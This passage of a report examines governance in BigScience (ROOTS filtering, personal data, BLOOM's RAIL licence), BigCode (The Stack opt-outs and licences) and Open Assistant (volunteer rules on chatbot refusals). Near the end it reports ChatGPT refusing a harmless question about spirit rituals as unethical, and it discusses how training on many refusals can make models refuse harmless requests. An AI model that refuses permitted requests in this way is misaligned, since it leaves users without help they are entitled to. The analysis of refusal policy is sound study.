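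Laurençon and colleagues report that a bug in the processing software restricted the code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to files under the GNU General Public License, the best-known copyleft licence. Code makes up about a tenth of ROOTS, so the bug determined the licences for a large part of the dataset.

### Who set the filters

BigScience wanted text "written by humans for humans", regardless of topic. The people who picked the sources were supposed to decide on content, and the filters were supposed to remove only spam, stray page code and other junk.

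To filter the web text, the data team chose what a program would measure on each page, and native speakers set the cut-offs for their own language. The measures included how much a page repeated itself and what share of its words were grammatical words such as "the" and "of". Pages that spammers generate to attract search engines have few of these words, because they consist mostly of search terms. Speakers used a visual tool to see which pages each cut-off would remove before they chose. BigScience used OSCAR only for the 13 languages in which speakers had set the cut-offs.

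The filters removed 5 per cent of the Basque pages and 49 per cent of the Bengali ones. These figures can't show whether the Bengali pages were worse or the Bengali speakers were stricter.

Speakers had less freedom over the word lists for catching pornography, the most sensitive filter. The centre set the policy, and speakers worked out which words it covered. It told them to keep only words that people always use in a sexual sense, and to remove all insults, all words for race or sexual orientation, and any word with a medical, scientific or everyday use. Le Scao and colleagues explain this caution by pointing to an earlier dataset, from which a similar list had removed text by and about LGBTQ+ people and text in African American English. BigScience's lists removed about 1 per cent of the documents in each language.

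### Personal data

The sharpest recorded disagreement was over which personal details to remove from the web text. BigScience searched for them with patterns, such as the typical form of a phone number. Strict patterns miss some real phone numbers, but loose ones also catch harmless numbers, and a model trained on text with too many numbers blanked out may not learn to handle dates and quantities. Members of several working groups argued about how strict the patterns should be, and Jernite and colleagues write that this "tested the consensus-based decision process" before the groups settled on a final set.

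They agreed to replace email addresses, social media handles, internet addresses, and identifiers such as phone and credit card numbers, but not people's names. The project applied the search patterns only to OSCAR, which it considered the riskiest source, and accepted some false matches. Laurençon and colleagues concede that the removal was "still far from exhaustive".

Volunteers had also built a more capable tool, muliwai, which used language models to recognise names and other details in more than 100 languages and checked its results by translating each sentence and searching again. BigScience did not use it on ROOTS because, according to Laurençon and colleagues, the dataset was very large, nobody had fully assessed how the changes would affect training, and the date for the supercomputer was approaching. At a two-month event, 55 people prepared examples of personal data in nine languages,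 but this work also benefited later projects more than BLOOM. The groups therefore chose their compromise from the methods that could be ready in time.

### The data organisation that BigScience planned

BigScience planned to create a lasting body to look after the training text. Data providers such as libraries, archives and newspapers would supply text to data hosts, institutions in the same region that would store it for at least a year and control access. The hosts would honour legitimate requests to remove material. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) sets out the full design.

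BigScience wanted regional hosts because an institution close to the people who supplied the text could better judge whether a proposed use matched what they had intended, and would usually be subject to the same laws. It looked for partners in the United States, Japan, Kenya, France and Vietnam.

In BigScience's early slides, *Data Stewardship Organization*, the planners considered setting up the organisation as a trust, a nonprofit or one of several kinds of company. They were still asking who would make decisions, who would be liable and what the organisation would own.

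Le Scao and colleagues write that they were "not able to fully establish" the organisation before training began, but the project carried out parts of the plan by other means. It asked some providers, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for explicit permission and wrote a standard agreement between providers and hosts. It also kept the sources separate until late in the processing so that it could follow each source's terms. After training, it published 223 of the 498 parts of ROOTS and held back the rest because of licences, privacy risks or agreements with the owners. Researchers who needed the whole dataset could apply to join a project to study it.

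This was more careful than EleutherAI's release of the whole Pile. But the planned right of removal could only have applied to the dataset, since BLOOM would already have been trained on the text.

### Why BigScience wrote its own licence

BigScience intended from the start to publish BLOOM's weights so that people who had no part in building the model could study it. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022), in *Social Context of LLMs*, recount that participants first discussed a non-commercial licence. The participants dropped the idea because they found commercial use hard to define, and because whether someone made money from the model often had little to do with how much harm it might cause. A government, for example, could use it to screen asylum seekers without earning anything.

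BigScience restricted particular uses of BLOOM directly, with a Responsible AI License. Ideas for the list of restricted uses came from the model's documentation, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the draft of the European Union's AI Act. The account doesn't mention a vote on the final text, or anyone arguing for an ordinary open source licence. Someone probably made that argument, since many participants came from open source software.

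The licence, dated 19 May (BigScience, 2022), covers the model, while the project's code is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Anyone may use, change, share or sell BLOOM without paying, but the licence forbids 13 uses. Several are malicious acts, such as exploiting minors, harassing or impersonating people, or spreading false information to hurt them. Others involve discrimination or manipulation. Users also may not publish the model's text without making clear that a machine wrote it. They may not use the model to make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights, to give medical advice, or to produce information for policing, courts, immigration or asylum procedures.

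Some of these rules are very broad. Read literally, the last one would stop a charity from using BLOOM to help refugees apply for asylum. Another forbids any use that breaks an applicable law, which would bar a dissident from using the model to write criticism that the government has outlawed. According to The Turing Way's *Machine Learning Model Licenses*, a guide for researchers, BigScience answered worries about excessive restrictions by saying that the licensor could grant exceptions. The charity would still have to find someone with the authority to grant one.

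BLOOM's licence requires anyone who distributes the model, offers it as an online service or publishes an altered version to impose the licence's restrictions on their own users. This requirement resembles copyleft, although people may otherwise choose their own terms for their versions. The licence also counts a model as a derivative if someone trains it on BLOOM's output to make it behave similarly.

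### Whether anyone can enforce it

To enforce the licence, someone has to notice a breach and then take legal action. Solaiman (2023) warns in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that legal action can take a lot of the owner's time and money. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, support such licences but describe the tools for detecting violations as "severely lacking". Software that scans for copied code might show that a program contains BLOOM, but it would be much less able to show that somebody was using the program to harass people.

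It is also unclear who would bring the case. The licence is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience", who never formed a legal entity. Most were volunteers who had moved on to other work by the time anyone could breach the licence. Hugging Face would be the obvious candidate, but it is uncertain whether it could sue on behalf of everyone else.

More fundamentally, the licence depends on a right that the law may not recognise. Normally, someone who breaks a condition of a copyright licence infringes the copyright. But Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, because no human wrote them and because they are functional, like the parts of a machine. If so, the licensor would have to rely on contract law. A contract generally binds only the people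 who agreed to it, so someone who got BLOOM from a third party might not be bound. McDuff and colleagues note that no court has tested these clauses.

BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. It could not reach downloaded copies, so its right to restrict misuse had little practical effect.

*Open RAIL M Unclear* (Mitchell, 2023) examines a later version of the licence that works in much the same way. Mitchell was unsure how far the drafters wanted to express ethical concern and how far they actually wanted to take action against unethical uses. BigScience's supporters could reply that a licence can discourage people without a lawsuit. That is plausible for hospitals, police forces and large companies, whose lawyers read licences, but much less so for someone who is already committing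 fraud. The licence will therefore probably affect sometimes beneficial uses, such as medical advice, more than the malicious uses that almost everyone would want to prevent.

### Is BLOOM open?

The main objection in principle is that a model whose licence forbids certain uses isn't open source under the Open Source Initiative's rules. ScanCode's licence database lists the BLOOM licence as "Proprietary Free", meaning that the work is free of charge but subject to the owner's restrictions.

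BigScience's drafters blamed much of the trouble on the licence's name. In *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, they recall that people kept asking whether BLOOM was open and whether they could share modified versions. They answered yes to both, and decided that the name "RAIL" had not made this clear. They therefore wrote a version of the licence for any model and called it OpenRAIL-M, where the M stands for model.

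This reply shows that BLOOM is much freer than most proprietary software, since anyone can download it, modify it and sell the result, but it doesn't answer the objection that people aren't free to use the model for any purpose. The two sides meant different things by "open", and the objectors were right under the older meaning. Whether the restrictions were worth having is a separate question that depends mostly on whether they prevent any harm. A working group of the Open Source Initiative later assessed BLOOM's openness. BigCode, the successor project for program code, adopted its own version of the licence.

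Many other developers adopted similar terms. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face in 2025. Of those with a licence, about 12 per cent had one that restricted users' behaviour, and about 62 per cent had an ordinary open source licence. The count of restrictive licences includes those that companies such as Meta wrote for their own models, so it doesn't measure how many developers copied BigScience. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as growing, but they also cite an earlier finding that the share had passed 20 per cent by about the end of 2023. If the two figures are comparable, the number of models with restrictive licences has grown, but their share has fallen relative to models with open source licences. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, for example, restricted the use of its V3 model and then released its next major model, R1, under the permissive MIT licence.

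### Fixed dates and paid staff

BigScience could train BLOOM only when the supercomputer was available, so the dataset had to be finished by a fixed date. According to Akiki and colleagues, the project should have set rules for governing data first, then searched for sources, prepared the text, analysed it, and used the analysis to improve the rules. Instead, the groups had to do much of this work at the same time, with mixed success. The clearest example is the unfinished data organisation, since people were collecting text for it to govern while others were still asking who would run it.

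BigScience would have lost its computing time if it had kept talking, so it couldn't leave things as they were until everyone agreed, as groups normally do. Whichever option was ready therefore had an advantage when an argument went unresolved. Akiki and colleagues write that Hugging Face often dealt with such difficulties by "dedicating some resources" to them, and doubt that the project would have achieved what it did otherwise. They don't explain whether the company's staff persuaded the objectors, did the missing work or simply made the choice.

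Hugging Face also paid two programme managers, one full-time and one part-time. The project had no legal entity, so it could not pay volunteers or cover their expenses. The organisers considered creating one but decided it would take too long. The informal arrangement made it easier for employees of technology companies to take part without their managers' formal approval, but harder for companies whose lawyers wanted an official partner. It also gave people who were paid for their time more influence over urgent decisions.

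More than 1,200 people registered, and the organisers traced 365 contributors. That figure probably undercounts the people who influenced decisions, because someone who spent months arguing about the charter may have left no trace in a dataset or a program. The traced contributors lived in 38 countries, and the largest group came from the United States.

Almost 70 per cent of the 24 people who answered the closing survey said they would join a follow-up project, but those 24 were only 2 per cent of the people who registered, too few to show how satisfied participants were overall. Akiki and colleagues also report no survey question about whether people who lost an argument thought they had been treated fairly.

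Respondents mostly liked the project, which makes their complaints more informative than their praise. They rated communication highly within their own groups but much lower between groups. Some disliked the dominance of English, and some who joined late had struggled to find their way among so many groups and channels. BigScience's form of consensus depended on people hearing about decisions in other groups that affected them, so poor communication between groups would have kept some objections from being raised. When asked what a future project should do differently, most respondents wanted more funding, a chance to join earlier and "a bit more steering".

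## BigCode: letting programmers withdraw their code

BigCode copied BigScience's open working groups, but two companies ran it. Harm de Vries, a researcher at the business software company ServiceNow, suggested to Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face that they build models for code the way BigScience had built BLOOM. The companies signed a research agreement and announced the project in September 2022. Its best-known products are The Stack, a dataset of code, and StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on it.

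BigScience could hardly ask permission from the people who wrote crawled web pages, because it didn't know who they were. But programmers publish code on GitHub under a username, in folders called repositories, so BigCode could show each programmer which of their repositories it had taken and offer to remove them.

### Who could overrule the companies

Anyone with a professional research background and some time could apply to join BigCode, which had 675 participants when StarCoder came out in May 2023. Participants could join any working group or propose a new one, subject to the steering committee's approval. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes how disputes were supposed to be settled. If the community couldn't settle a question, the working group's lead would organise more discussion. If that failed, the steering committee would break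 the tie.

De Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face led the committee, supported by an original core team of six other employees of the two companies. Before the public announcement, the organisers had chosen their main goal, to match Codex, a code model that OpenAI offered only as an online service. ServiceNow had also spent several months collecting the data.

Hughes and colleagues don't mention any decision that participants could have forced on the companies. Participants had no vote or veto against the committee, which managed the research strategy and publication plans. ServiceNow provided a computing cluster for SantaCoder, a small first model, and Hugging Face provided one with 512 chips for StarCoder. The companies' employees put in about as much time as six full-time staff. The project estimated that volunteers gave at least as much in total, spread over hundreds of people.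 Nobody outside the two companies had power comparable to that of the public bodies behind BigScience's supercomputer, which could block a dataset.

The participants still shaped much of the work. Legal specialists drew up the list of acceptable licences, and volunteers reviewed code samples to decide which kinds of file were worth keeping. For the second StarCoder, 15 of them inspected about 1,000 file types and threw out 130. The companies had little reason to overrule these choices. They also needed the volunteers' expertise, which must have given the volunteers some informal influence. It is hard to tell how much, because the governance card records no disputes that reached the committee.

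People outside the project had the clearest right against the companies. Any programmer could tell BigCode to leave out their repositories, and the committee could not judge their reasons.

### Which licences counted as permission

As a starting point, BigCode treated a permissive licence as a sign that a programmer was willing to have their code used, since people who attach an open source licence to their code usually want others to reuse it. Hughes and colleagues place such a licence somewhere between implicit and explicit consent, and acknowledge that many programmers chose theirs before code models existed and could not have had training in mind.

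According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack*, ServiceNow downloaded the files of about 137 million public repositories, and a program looked for a licence in each one. It found none in roughly 81 per cent of them, and BigCode left those out. A file went into the dataset if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence.

*The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented the first version of the dataset, with 3.1 terabytes of code. It allowed code under 18 licences, including three weak copyleft ones, the Mozilla, Eclipse and GNU Lesser General Public Licences. These let people use the code inside a proprietary program, but anyone who distributes a changed version of the code itself has to share it on the same terms. The second version, in December 2022, dropped all three and extended the list to 193 permissive licences. The dataset still doubled in size,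 mostly because it now covered 358 programming languages instead of 30.

BigCode's question-and-answer page, *The Stack*, records the removal without explaining it. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) gave two reasons for excluding copyleft code from the next dataset. They weren't sure what the copyleft community thought about training, and there was relatively little of this code. The first reason shows respect for copyleft authors, but the second means that BigCode gave up little data by excluding their code, so the decision is weak evidence of what it would have done if they had owned half the code it wanted.

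### How a removal request worked

In November 2022 BigCode launched a website called "Am I in The Stack". A programmer could enter a GitHub username to see which of that user's repositories were in the dataset. A link opened a removal request on GitHub with those repositories already listed. The programmer could delete entries from the list or write "all", and could also ask BigCode to remove records of changes and discussions.

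BigCode accepted a withdrawal request if the username of the account that sent it matched that of the repositories' owner. The project stored the request and left the code out of the dataset from the next version on. It planned to publish a new version every three months.

Withdrawn code was harder to remove from copies of The Stack that people had already downloaded. BigCode required these users to agree to switch to the newest usable version, but it could not delete their old copies. It also planned to stop distributing the dataset in its existing form if it could no longer maintain it.

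The December version left out only code whose owners had asked for its removal by 15 November, the day BigCode introduced the tool. Anyone who asked the next day had to wait for the March 2023 version, which covered requests up to 9 February and which BigCode used for StarCoder.

### Giving credit for copied code

The governance card contradicts the dataset's terms on attribution clauses, which require anyone who reuses code to credit its author. Hughes and colleagues write that BigCode kept only licences without such a clause, because nobody could guarantee that a model would give credit when it reproduced someone's code. But the terms of use, which the same card summarises, require users of The Stack to honour attribution clauses "when required".

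The terms are almost certainly right about what the dataset contains. Most permissive licences, including MIT, require people to keep authorship notices, so a version of The Stack without code under such licences would have been tiny. Perhaps the card refers to a narrower kind of clause, but it doesn't define one. The mistake matters because the card was supposed to tell outsiders what BigCode had done with their work. A programmer who read it could have concluded that MIT-licensed code was excluded and never checked whether the dataset included theirs.

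In practice, BigCode made users responsible for giving credit and gave them some tools to do it. The Stack included a record of each file's origin. With SantaCoder, BigCode also released an attribution tool that compares generated code with the training data. A fast test shows whether the code is in the dataset, and a slower full-text search finds likely sources.

For the second StarCoder, Lozhkov and colleagues built a version of the fast test that takes up about 70 gigabytes, far less than the data itself. It finds only long passages that match exactly, so renaming a few variables could be enough to make it miss a copy, and the user then has to use the slower search. Neither tool helps unless the user checks. Both can also point to the wrong person, because when several repositories contained the same file, The Stack listed only the first in alphabetical order, which might belong to someone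 who had copied it.

*Legal issue(s)*, an unsigned complaint on Hugging Face's site, rejects the whole arrangement. It argues that a permissive licence grants rights only to people who follow its conditions, so whoever assembles the dataset can't leave those conditions for others to fulfil. Whether a court would agree is uncertain, but BigCode did copy the code first and ask its users to handle attribution.

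### What silence meant

When BigCode prepared the data for StarCoder, 44 people had opted out. People had downloaded The Stack about 50,200 times by 3 May 2023, but downloads can't be used to calculate a refusal rate because they count people who wanted to use the code, some of them repeatedly. The calculation would need the number of programmers who knew that their code was in the dataset and that they could remove it. Hughes and colleagues don't give that number. They mention announcements on Twitter, a few events and talks with particular organisations, but no messages to the owners of the repositories, who probably numbered in the millions. The 44 opt-outs could mean that nearly everyone approved or that almost no one had heard of The Stack.

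Between January and March 2023, BigCode members held interviews and workshops with 50 people, mainly from North America and Europe, to find out what programmers thought. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed code, all liked the "Am I in The Stack" tool, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. They said it was better to know and to have a choice.

The programmers in the study were not typical. BigCode found them through the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute that employed someone who co-wrote the governance card, through *The Turing Way*, and at two events about open data and data rights. People who attend such events tend to favour sharing, and they were giving their opinion of the tool to the people who had made it. The study is therefore decent evidence that programmers value being told, but very weak evidence that they would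 consent.

The people who did opt out are just as unrepresentative in the other direction. An early version of the form asked for their reasons, and several recurred. Some people wanted an opt-in rule. Others thought it unfair to use their code without paying them, or worried that someone might trace a model's output back to them and hold them liable. Some had left personal information in their files, and some thought their code was too bad to learn from. Hughes and colleagues don't report how many people gave each answer. A faster opt-out wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the lack of an opt-in rule, because BigCode had already used the code by the time they could refuse.

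That argument continued in public in *Opt-out form*, a discussion on Hugging Face's site. A defender of the dataset called it a practical middle ground, saying that other developers took code from GitHub secretly and offered no way to opt out. A critic replied that this was a false choice and that BigCode could have asked for permission. A third person said that the Apache 2.0 licence explicitly grants a right to copy, but that releasing code under it did not amount to informed consent because the licence was written long before anyone sold language models.

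The critic is right that secret scraping wasn't the only alternative. But an opt-in dataset would have been much smaller, since it would contain only code from people who had heard of the project and bothered to sign up. For version 1, BigCode's defenders could reasonably say that a permissive licence is already a kind of opt-in.

More people objected as the dataset became better known. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats* counts 1,664 entries where BigCode receives removal requests. Some people may have filed more than one, and opinions about AI training may have hardened since 2022. Still, the increase suggests that the early figure of 44 was low in large part because few programmers knew they could refuse.

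### Code that its author could not remove

BigCode let the owner of a repository decide whether to withdraw its code, following GitHub's own rules. This made requests easy to check, but the owner often isn't the author. A popular project may contain the work of thousands of people, and only those who control its account can withdraw it. Their decision applies to all of the code, whether or not the other contributors agree.

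Opting out removed only a programmer's original code, but open source licences allow other people to copy it into their own repositories. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that copies are hard to eliminate. Roughly 40 per cent of the permissively licensed files were duplicates or near-duplicates of others. BigCode already had software for finding duplicates, so it could have searched for matching files whenever it approved a request. But it would then have had to decide who wrote the code first. *Open code LLMs and Software Heritage*, a set of slides on the lessons of this work, gives the question "who is the real right owner?" as the reason opt-out is complex.

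Finally, the right to withdraw code was strong before a model was trained but nearly worthless for that model afterwards. Removing a repository from the next version of The Stack did not change StarCoder, which had already been trained, and Hughes and colleagues note that nobody has a reliable way to remove particular information from a trained model.

### Software Heritage's conditions

For its second dataset BigCode turned to Software Heritage, a nonprofit that archives the world's public source code. In October 2023 Software Heritage (2023) published three conditions for training models on its archive:

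- Developers must release the resulting model under a suitable open licence, with the documentation and tools people need to use it.
- They must identify the training data precisely, for example by publishing the archive's identifier for each file.
- Where possible, they should give authors a way to exclude their code before training begins.

Software Heritage reasoned that companies were already building such models and would continue regardless, so it was more useful to ask how they built them and who benefited.

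The Stack v2 and StarCoder2 followed in February 2024. This time the chip company NVIDIA joined ServiceNow and Hugging Face in agreeing to train the models. BigCode announced the coming training run on X and gave programmers until 20 November 2023 to opt out. It then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. These held 22,066 of the dataset's several hundred million files.

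Lozhkov and colleagues changed the rule about licences too. They continued to exclude copyleft code, but they now included files for which their software found no licence at all. Under ordinary copyright law, publishing code without a licence gives nobody permission to reuse it. The new dataset therefore included code from people who had given no permission, while excluding code from people who had allowed reuse on condition of sharing. Lozhkov and colleagues explain why they excluded copyleft code but give no reason for including unlicensed files. They also state that BigCode's decisions had always favoured the more responsible option, even when this hurt adoption or research, which is hard to reconcile with the decision to include unlicensed files.

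Including unlicensed code made BigCode rely far more on opt-out. In version 1, it could cite the licence as a first sign of consent and treat removal as a second chance for owners to decide. With unlicensed code, the only sign of consent was that the owner had not opted out.

Software Heritage nevertheless called StarCoder2 "fully aligned" with its principles, in *Pioneering the Future of Code Preservation and AI with StarCoder2* (2024). This is defensible on the wording of Software Heritage's conditions. BigCode published the identifiers and had a removal process before training. The model came with a RAIL-type licence, which the Open Source Initiative would not accept as open source, but Software Heritage had asked only for a "suitable" open licence. Its conditions don't mention whether the original code has a licence.

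The conditions were partly enforceable. The Stack v2 contained identifiers instead of the files, and under Hugging Face's *Terms of Use for The Stack v2*, anyone who wanted to download the files in bulk needed an agreement with Software Heritage and Inria, a French research institute. Software Heritage could therefore refuse someone bulk access to the files.

But this worked only for model developers who wanted the archive's help. Ludovic Courtès, a free software developer, was unhappy about language models but defended Software Heritage on a mailing list. He pointed out that Hugging Face had chosen to accept the conditions when it could have scraped the code without asking anyone.

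### Removal requests in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, supporters of Software Heritage's approach began a two-year project to build technology for it, according to IEEE Spectrum's *CodeCommons Is a New Project for Open Source Coding AIs* (2025). Meanwhile, programmers complained that the existing process had stalled. One commenter in *Opt-out form* counted more than 1,700 requests and thought that BigCode had not yet acted on the earliest. In *Legal issue(s)*, a programmer called arborelia found that BigCode had removed their code from version 2.1 but that Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1. BigCode's *Am I in The Stack?* confirms that StarCoder2 was trained on version 2.0.1, so code that BigCode had agreed to remove could still be available to download and in the model's training data.

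The original Stack went even longer without an update. Hugging Face lists version 1.3, which removes repositories whose owners opted out before 29 July 2026. The previous version covered requests up to February 2023. BigCode had planned an update every three months and had said it would stop distributing the dataset if it couldn't keep up the updates. Almost three and a half years passed between the two cut-off dates, and people went on downloading the dataset.

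Version 1.3 also removes code from accounts that no longer exist on GitHub. This fixed a gap, since someone who has deleted their account can't send a request from it. The Stack v2 has a similar problem, because Software Heritage keeps copies of repositories after their owners take them down.

The Stack v3, released in 2026, covers 224 million repositories as they stood in August 2025 and again includes unlicensed files. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* warns that the full version may contain passwords and other personal data, and that users are responsible for removing them. A smaller version for training leaves out most of this information. Hugging Face applied opt-out requests before the release and promises to do so before every later one.

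According to DeepLearning.AI's *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, Hugging Face's code research team, not BigCode, made this dataset, and it thanked the BigCode community for its earlier work on filters and governance. Hugging Face did not need a vote of the old working groups to continue the series. It also relied less on Software Heritage, using the archive's list of repositories to find code but downloading the files directly from GitHub. The dataset includes those files, so users no longer need Software Heritage's agreement to get them.

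The release led to an argument among the volunteers behind NixOS, a free operating system. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor asked someone with control of the project's account to withdraw its repositories, because the contributor could not do so alone. Others answered that the project's MIT licence allows any use, and that people who want to forbid some uses should object when they choose a licence. One said that companies had surely trained on the code already. The contributor replied that opting out had no downside and might keep the code out of future models. Several people wanted the code to stay in, because models trained on it would be better at helping NixOS users. One participant put the question on the agenda of NixOS's steering committee, which would probably make the final decision.

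## Open Assistant: volunteers decide when a chatbot should refuse

Volunteers started Open Assistant in early 2023 to build a free alternative to ChatGPT. Participants in BigScience and BigCode argued mostly about what text to collect and how to license the result. Open Assistant's volunteers collected example conversations for fine-tuning, so they also had to decide how a chatbot should respond to potentially harmful requests.

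Andreas Köpf, Yannic Kilcher, Huu Nguyen and Christoph Schuhmann founded Open Assistant. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the project had a team of more than 20 developers and specialists and a separate team for moderation and documentation. LAION sponsored the project, gave it legal advice and was the official contact for its website. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 small tasks. The resulting dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 ratings of their quality. Software generated 8,576 of the messages, and people submitted the rest.

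### How a question got into the dataset

Suppose a volunteer submitted the question "Can I take ibuprofen after drinking wine?" on the website. Three other volunteers would review it. They would mark whether it was spam and whether it broke a rule, for example by revealing someone's private details. They could also rate it on five-point scales for qualities such as politeness and creativity. The software turned the reviews into a score, and the question continued only if the score was at least 0.6. Köpf and colleagues don't define this score. If it was the share of reviewers who accepted the question, at least two of the three had to accept it.

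The question then entered a lottery, because writing questions was popular and answering them took much more effort. When the team published the dataset, 52,159 questions were still unanswered, almost a third of all messages.

If the lottery picked the question, other volunteers wrote replies as the chatbot. Each reply went through three reviews with the same threshold, and three volunteers ranked the competing replies. Someone then continued the conversation as the user. Because a message could have several replies, the result was a branching tree, which the software aimed to grow to nine messages. The team changed these settings during data collection, so different settings may have applied to earlier messages.

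Volunteers could also flag a message. The software deleted a reply with more than four red flags and abandoned the whole tree if the opening question had that many. If each person could flag a message only once, automatic deletion required at least five people, more than the three assigned reviewers. The software also halted a conversation when more than 25 people had skipped replying to it. A question that nobody wanted to answer was therefore likely to be dropped rather than get a refusal that a model could learn from.

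Moderators had much more power than reviewers. They checked messages that volunteers had labelled as hateful, sexual or otherwise against the rules, and they could delete a message, or everything a person had written, at their discretion. Deleting a message also deleted the replies beneath it, even if they were acceptable on their own. Moderators could find troublemakers using a "Trollboard", which ranked volunteers by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. Köpf and colleagues don't mention any way to appeal.

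The team also banned people who pasted in answers from ChatGPT, and searched for phrases such as "as a large language model" to catch them. The search may also have caught volunteers who were following the rules, which required them to remind users who asked about risky subjects that the assistant was a language model and could be wrong.

### Warning instead of refusing

LAION's *Guidelines* set out what volunteers should write when they played the chatbot. Several of the rules affect refusals:

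| Request | What the volunteer should do |
|---|---|
| Advice on a risky subject, such as medicine, law or chemistry | Explain the dangers, admit that the assistant may be wrong, and tell the user to consult a professional before acting |
| An opinion | Give at least two common viewpoints, and present neither as the assistant's own |
| Information that could be used for self-harm | Withhold it if there is a plausible suspicion that the user intends self-harm |
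| Personal details of someone else | Withhold them unless they are public |
| Text that encourages violence, paedophilia or violating other people's rights | Don't write it |
| Text that breaks the law of Germany, the UK, the US or the volunteer's own country | Don't write it |
| Any other clear question | Don't dodge it |

Köpf and colleagues say they drew on informed consent, the medical principle that patients may accept a risk once they understand it. They wanted the assistant to explain the danger and let the user decide, rather than refuse whole categories of request. They wanted it to turn down only requests for illegal or "highly inappropriate" content.

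This makes sense when the person asking is the one at risk. Someone asking about ibuprofen and wine will probably look elsewhere if the chatbot refuses, and may not find a warning there. It makes much less sense when somebody else would get hurt, because the victim hasn't consented. The guidelines only partly covered such cases. They ruled out *encouraging* violence, but instructions can help someone commit violence without encouraging it. They didn't mention weapons, drugs or hacking, and mentioned chemistry only as a subject that needed a warning. A volunteer who got a question about explosives therefore had to work out whether an answer would be legal.

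Few volunteers can have known the laws of all the countries on the list. Germany was probably included because LAION is based there. Including the volunteer's own country protected people who could have faced prosecution for what they wrote, but it also made the policy depend on where the writer lived. A volunteer in a country that outlaws blasphemy had to leave out things that a volunteer in Spain could write for the same dataset. BigScience's licence for BLOOM has a similar weakness, because it forbids any use that breaks an applicable law.

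Volunteers who ranked replies had to put accuracy and helpfulness first. They also had to mark down replies that lacked adequate warnings or obscured the answer with unnecessary detail. LAION gave them no test for telling an adequate warning from an unnecessary one, so whoever ranked the replies decided.

The rules for writers didn't always match the labels reviewers used. The guidelines had no rule against writing legal sexual content, but reviewers had a label for it, and moderators examined whatever got that label. So moderators decided whether an explicit story stayed in the dataset.

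### Requests that volunteers weren't supposed to write

People writing the user's messages were not allowed to jailbreak the assistant (trick it into ignoring its restrictions) or make requests that left it "no other choice but to refuse". This rule probably affected refusals more than any other.

This made sense because an open website would probably have attracted many provocations, which other volunteers would have had to read. A model trained on many refusals may also start refusing harmless requests.

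But the rule probably also left the models with few refusals to learn from. The team trained them to reproduce only the chatbot's side of each conversation. If everyone followed the rules, the dataset contained plenty of careful answers to medical questions and hardly any requests for help with poisoning a neighbour. A model that later gets such a request has to extrapolate from the replies it has seen on dangerous subjects, which give a warning and then an answer. Volunteers would also seldom have compared a refusal with a helpful answer to a plainly harmful request, so their rankings could teach a model little about which was better.

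It is hard to tell how much this mattered in practice. Köpf and colleagues write that their models' answers were highly consistent with the guidelines, but they give no figures on refusals. They also warn that the models may behave unsafely and recommend using them only for academic research.

*OpenAssistant*, from heise online, describes an example from an early draft of the paper that shows the policy at its best. ChatGPT rejected a question about rituals for summoning spirits as unethical. Open Assistant gave an answer that seems harmless, explaining that such rituals depend on culture and religion and usually involve offerings of food.

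The draft also reported that people preferred an Open Assistant model to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, in 48.3 per cent of comparisons. The German technology news site heise online attributed part of this result to Open Assistant's lighter censorship and estimated that the figure would fall to about 40 per cent without some outliers. If heise online is right about the censorship, some people preferred Open Assistant because it refused less, but that doesn't show that its extra answers were safe.

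The team expected some operators to add separate safety models, which filter or modify unsuitable requests before the chatbot answers them. In March 2023, Shahul ES's *Reddit confessions dataset* added data for training such models. Each entry had a confidence score for its safety label, so people could filter the data by a threshold they chose. LAION's *Open Instruction Generalist* lists more moderation data and several models with names such as "Safetybot". Under this arrangement, whoever runs the chatbot decides how to handle clearly harmful requests, and can adjust the filter or leave it out without asking the volunteers.

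The people who trained the models could also change the chatbot's behaviour by adding other data. For one model based on Falcon, an open model with 40 billion parameters, the team combined the volunteers' conversations with five other datasets. Only about a third of the examples came from Open Assistant, and almost a fifth came from Vicuna, a dataset of answers written by a language model. The team banned volunteers for submitting answers from ChatGPT, but it added about 17,000 machine-written examples itself, along with any refusals they contained.

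### Who wrote the rules

In principle, any volunteer could propose changes to the guidelines. LAION invited people to rate each guideline in a survey, suggest changes on GitHub, or submit a pull request, which is a proposed edit to a project's files. According to LAION's instructions for contributors, at least one "owning reviewer" had to approve a pull request, and someone had to deal with any comments that reviewers had marked as blocking. The wider group of volunteers didn't vote, so one reviewer could approve a new rule on refusals for all 13,500 of them, provided no other reviewer blocked it.

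The public record doesn't show who drafted the rules about refusals, who proposed changes or what people disagreed about. Köpf and colleagues present the guidelines as a copy "at the present time", which suggests that the text had changed or might change, but the rules in their paper match those still on LAION's site. They don't report any results from the survey about individual guidelines.

The project's GitHub discussion board is little help in understanding how volunteers decided when the chatbot should refuse. Köpf's opening post, *Welcome to Open-Assistant Discussions!*, got no replies. The topics in LAION's *Open-Assistant Discussions* include handling spam on the website, badges for contributors and a proposal to let volunteers form teams.

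According to LAION, the developers communicated mostly on Discord, so any arguments about refusals probably took place there. There may also have been few arguments. In *Process #8*, a blog post about submitting a change to the website, a contributor recalls that the team accepted it very quickly. The contributor would have liked more discussion but guessed that the reviewers were busy. The change was to code rather than policy, but if the team was that busy, it may not have debated its guidelines at length either.

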